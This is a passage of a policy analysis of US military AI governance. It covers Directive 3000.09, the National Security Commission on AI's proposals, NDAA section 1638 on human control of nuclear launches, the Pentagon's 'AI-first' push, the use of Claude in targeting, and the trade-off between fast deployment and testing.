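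The directive has a larger gap on escalation. It aims to prevent unintended engagements, but an intended engagement can also widen a conflict, as when the allies in RAND's East Asian game sank the Chinese submarine. RAND had recommended evaluating how new systems affect escalation, but none of the checks that the 2023 version requires senior reviewers to make covers this.

### Influence and mere sequence

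The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already aimed to limit failures that could lead to unintended engagements. A Federation of American Scientists note from the time quotes its list of causes, which included failures of human-machine interaction. The drafters may have been influenced by the Defense Science Board's report on the Patriot accidents, which had asked for more operator control seven years earlier. However, an official with ordinary engineering experience could have written the same list without reading that report.

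The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapons systems in 2023, after RAND's two games and CNA's checklist. But it attributed the revision to advances in technology and changes in its own organisation and the security environment, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide the reviews, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

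Research could have reached the revision through Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for it. He is a political scientist who studies automation bias, and he published his nine-country survey with Kahn in the same year. The department therefore had access to such research, but that does not show that any particular experiment changed a clause. The new working group is less open to outsiders because its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so analysts from RAND or CNA cannot join.

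The link is stronger for targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision envisages moving from systems in which a person initiates an action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes drew on lessons from several sources, including "exercises, wargames" and a forecast of future security conditions.

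The spokesperson did not name any game, so outsiders cannot check what the players did or whether that supports the lesson. The revision also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### The Commission's remedies

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created, gave escalation more attention than the directive does. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of its 2021 final report, the commission warned that unchecked global use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation and make crises less stable. It nevertheless opposed a global ban. It judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable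 weapons, but saw little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous procedures.

The Commission's remedies were mainly diplomatic. It recommended that the United States declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China. It also recommended that the United States discuss with both countries the ways unsafe AI could widen a conflict, and agree testing standards with its allies. The Commission also wanted research on verifying future arms control agreements and preventing the spread of autonomous weapons.

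The Commission argued that promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches could help even though no one could verify them, because a government that trusts its rivals not to automate their launches has less reason to automate its own. The Commission called this situation a prisoner's dilemma, but its argument works only if the situation isn't one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by automating regardless of what the other does, so trusting a rival would not give a government a reason to hold back.

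The argument fits what game theorists call an assurance game. Suppose that if the rival keeps people in charge, a government values doing the same at 4 and automating at 3. If the rival automates, keeping people in charge is worth 1 and automating is worth 2. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps people in charge. The government should do so too if

4p + 1 × (1 − p) > 3p + 2 × (1 − p), so p > 0.5.

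With these invented values, even an unverifiable promise is useful if it raises p from 40% to 60%, but it does nothing if a government sees automation as an advantage in itself. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that some leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement would probably not change their minds.

### Section 1638

Congress adopted a principle close to the Commission's first recommendation in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. According to the text quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, US policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through how weapons function, how orders are validated, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. Nextgov's *FY2025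 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) notes that President Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed in Lima in November 2024 on human control of nuclear decisions.

The sequence suggests that the Commission's idea had spread, but the most direct claim of influence comes from Encode, an advocacy group. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says that Encode worked with the armed services committees to develop key parts of the section. Encode benefits from taking credit, but the claim is specific enough to be plausible. No comparable account links the section to CNA's nuclear study or the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise.

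The section protects the steps between a president's decision and a launch, but does much less about the information that leads to the decision. If the president in CNA's example ordered a strike after being misled by the word "likely", and officers carried it out by hand, they would have taken all the positive human actions that Congress asked for.

### Two proposals for more testing

The Future of Life Institute had proposed wider controls in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023). The paper warned of "artificial escalation", in which rival governments' AI systems respond to one another's moves and escalate a conflict. It recommended auditing, red-teaming and stress-testing AI systems before the military bought them, and research on reducing over-trust and keeping military decisions at human speed. Its recommendations do not mention a research centre or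 wargames, although a game with AI systems on both sides would be an obvious way to study this feedback.

Chaudhry and Klein also wanted Congress to write human control over lethal force into law. They argued that "appropriate levels" of judgment could mean very little judgment, and that Pentagon leaders could change the directive. The second argument looked stronger in June 2026, when President Trump ordered the directive rewritten.

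The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* gives a more detailed plan for nuclear systems. It proposes measuring how often a model invents facts when working with data similar to what it would handle in actual use. Testers would also attack the system and watch both the software and its operators. They would measure automation bias by having operators use the AI while tired, distracted or under pressure. The proposal assigns the work to government offices, with Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office carrying it out, and names none of the research centres.

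A test of whether tired officers miss more of the software's errors would be fairly short. If a rested officer catches 60% of the errors and a tired one catches 45%, testers would need about 170 planted errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, assuming the errors are independent. With two errors in each one-hour run, that means 85 runs with rested officers and 85 with tired ones. Ten crews, each doing one run at the start of a long shift and another at the end, could finish in nine shifts. Real errors would be less independent, so the test would need more runs, but it would still take weeks rather than years.

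### "AI-first"

The Pentagon issued three memoranda on technology on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One was an AI strategy for commanders and senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless that requirement is set by law. Directive 3000.09 is not a law, so in principle the board could waive some of the directive's testing rules.

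The strategy also required the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). In 2023, Chaudhry had asked for testing before purchase.

US forces were soon using a language model in a major war, the campaign against Iran called Operation Epic Fury. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, a Palantir targeting platform. Kane and Chaudhry report that it helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

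These totals do not measure how carefully anyone checked the targets. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the first 1,000, the checking would take about 167 hours of work, or about 24 hours for seven people working at the same time. At 20 seconds each, one person could do it in under six hours. A headquarters could manage either. As with DASH, the published figures do not cover mistaken approvals or rejections.

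The Pentagon and Anthropic also had a commercial dispute over the limits on such use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry link that decision to the dispute and say the department did not expand its capacity to evaluate models to match.

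The Pentagon also plans to field many more uncrewed weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 2027. Hegseth compared cheap drones with the English longbows that defeated a larger French army at Agincourt. RAND's game had raised the possibility that an adversary may be quicker to attack uncrewed forces. The milestones that Vincent lists concern careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander.

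### The overdue rewrite

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report relayed in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"). The 2023 version was apparently still in force in early December.

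The same report says that a draft United Nations text had required a person to check targets chosen by AI, until American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement. The new directive might still keep its rule on human judgment, since a government may accept a limit at home that it rejects in an international agreement.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to a hurried rewrite of the directive and asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced operators' control. Senator Gallego's office (2026) published six questions, including how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from killing American troops and whether an adversary might deliberately cause an accident so that allies would close their bases or airspace to US forces. Such an accident would be a good subject for a wargame because the danger lies in how several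 governments would react. A Senate panel later approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Fewer people to do the testing

Hegseth's 2025 cuts to the operational testing office also ended IDA's work there. The office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee that year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that, according to staff, the cuts left them with more programmes each, some in fields they did not know, and made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A halt to one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

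New technology often bypasses the Pentagon's independent testing office. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast purchasing routes. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whichever route a weapon takes, but for the other 95 or so programmes, the office does not check that the services have done it.

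A second GAO review, of 10 AI projects among more than 300, found similar problems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report, says that officials on four of the projects described requirements that did not follow the department's responsible-AI principles. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few for a precise estimate, since even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The division that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October.

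### Speed or testing first

Hegseth made the bluntest case for speed in January, when he said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI behaviour that does not fully match what people want. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes obstacles in testing and contracting as "operational risks". The reasoning is that delay can also kill troops by leaving them without a tool that would have helped them, and that rivals will not wait. Trump's June memorandum adds that commercial models have been reaching the public before the people responsible for national security.

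Some advocates of testing also criticise the old system. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many barriers overdue, and say that testing a system only once before using it indefinitely is obsolete because language models keep changing. They mainly argue that hasty deployment is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has identified how it fails, and then stop using it. The West Point cadets gave more weight to well-tested advisers, which lends this some support. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, told a conference that people must have confidence that AI will deliver violence only where they intend it.

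The disagreement turns partly on quantities that neither side has estimated. Let b be the military benefit of having a system for one week, d the delay in weeks, q the chance that testing would find and fix a fault that would otherwise do harm, and L the size of that harm. Testing first is worthwhile if

q × L > b × d.

A four-week delay with a 5% chance of finding such a fault is justified only if the harm would exceed 80 times the weekly benefit. A fault in a program that orders spare parts would rarely do that much harm, but a fault in one that helps warn a president of a nuclear attack easily could. It is therefore hard to defend applying either a 30-day rule or a long delay to every model. During a war the weekly benefit rises, which strengthens the case for speed, but the potential harm may rise too.

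The June memorandum calls for both rapid deployment and rigorous testing, and it plans an AI test range. Kane and Chaudhry object that it named no office responsible for ensuring that AI systems are reliable and provided no money for the work. Their objection is slightly unfair, because the memorandum gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, but somebody still has to apply those methods to each model. A test of tired operators could fit within 30 days if the crews, scenarios and analysts were ready beforehand, but the Pentagon has been cutting the staff of the office that would check such work.
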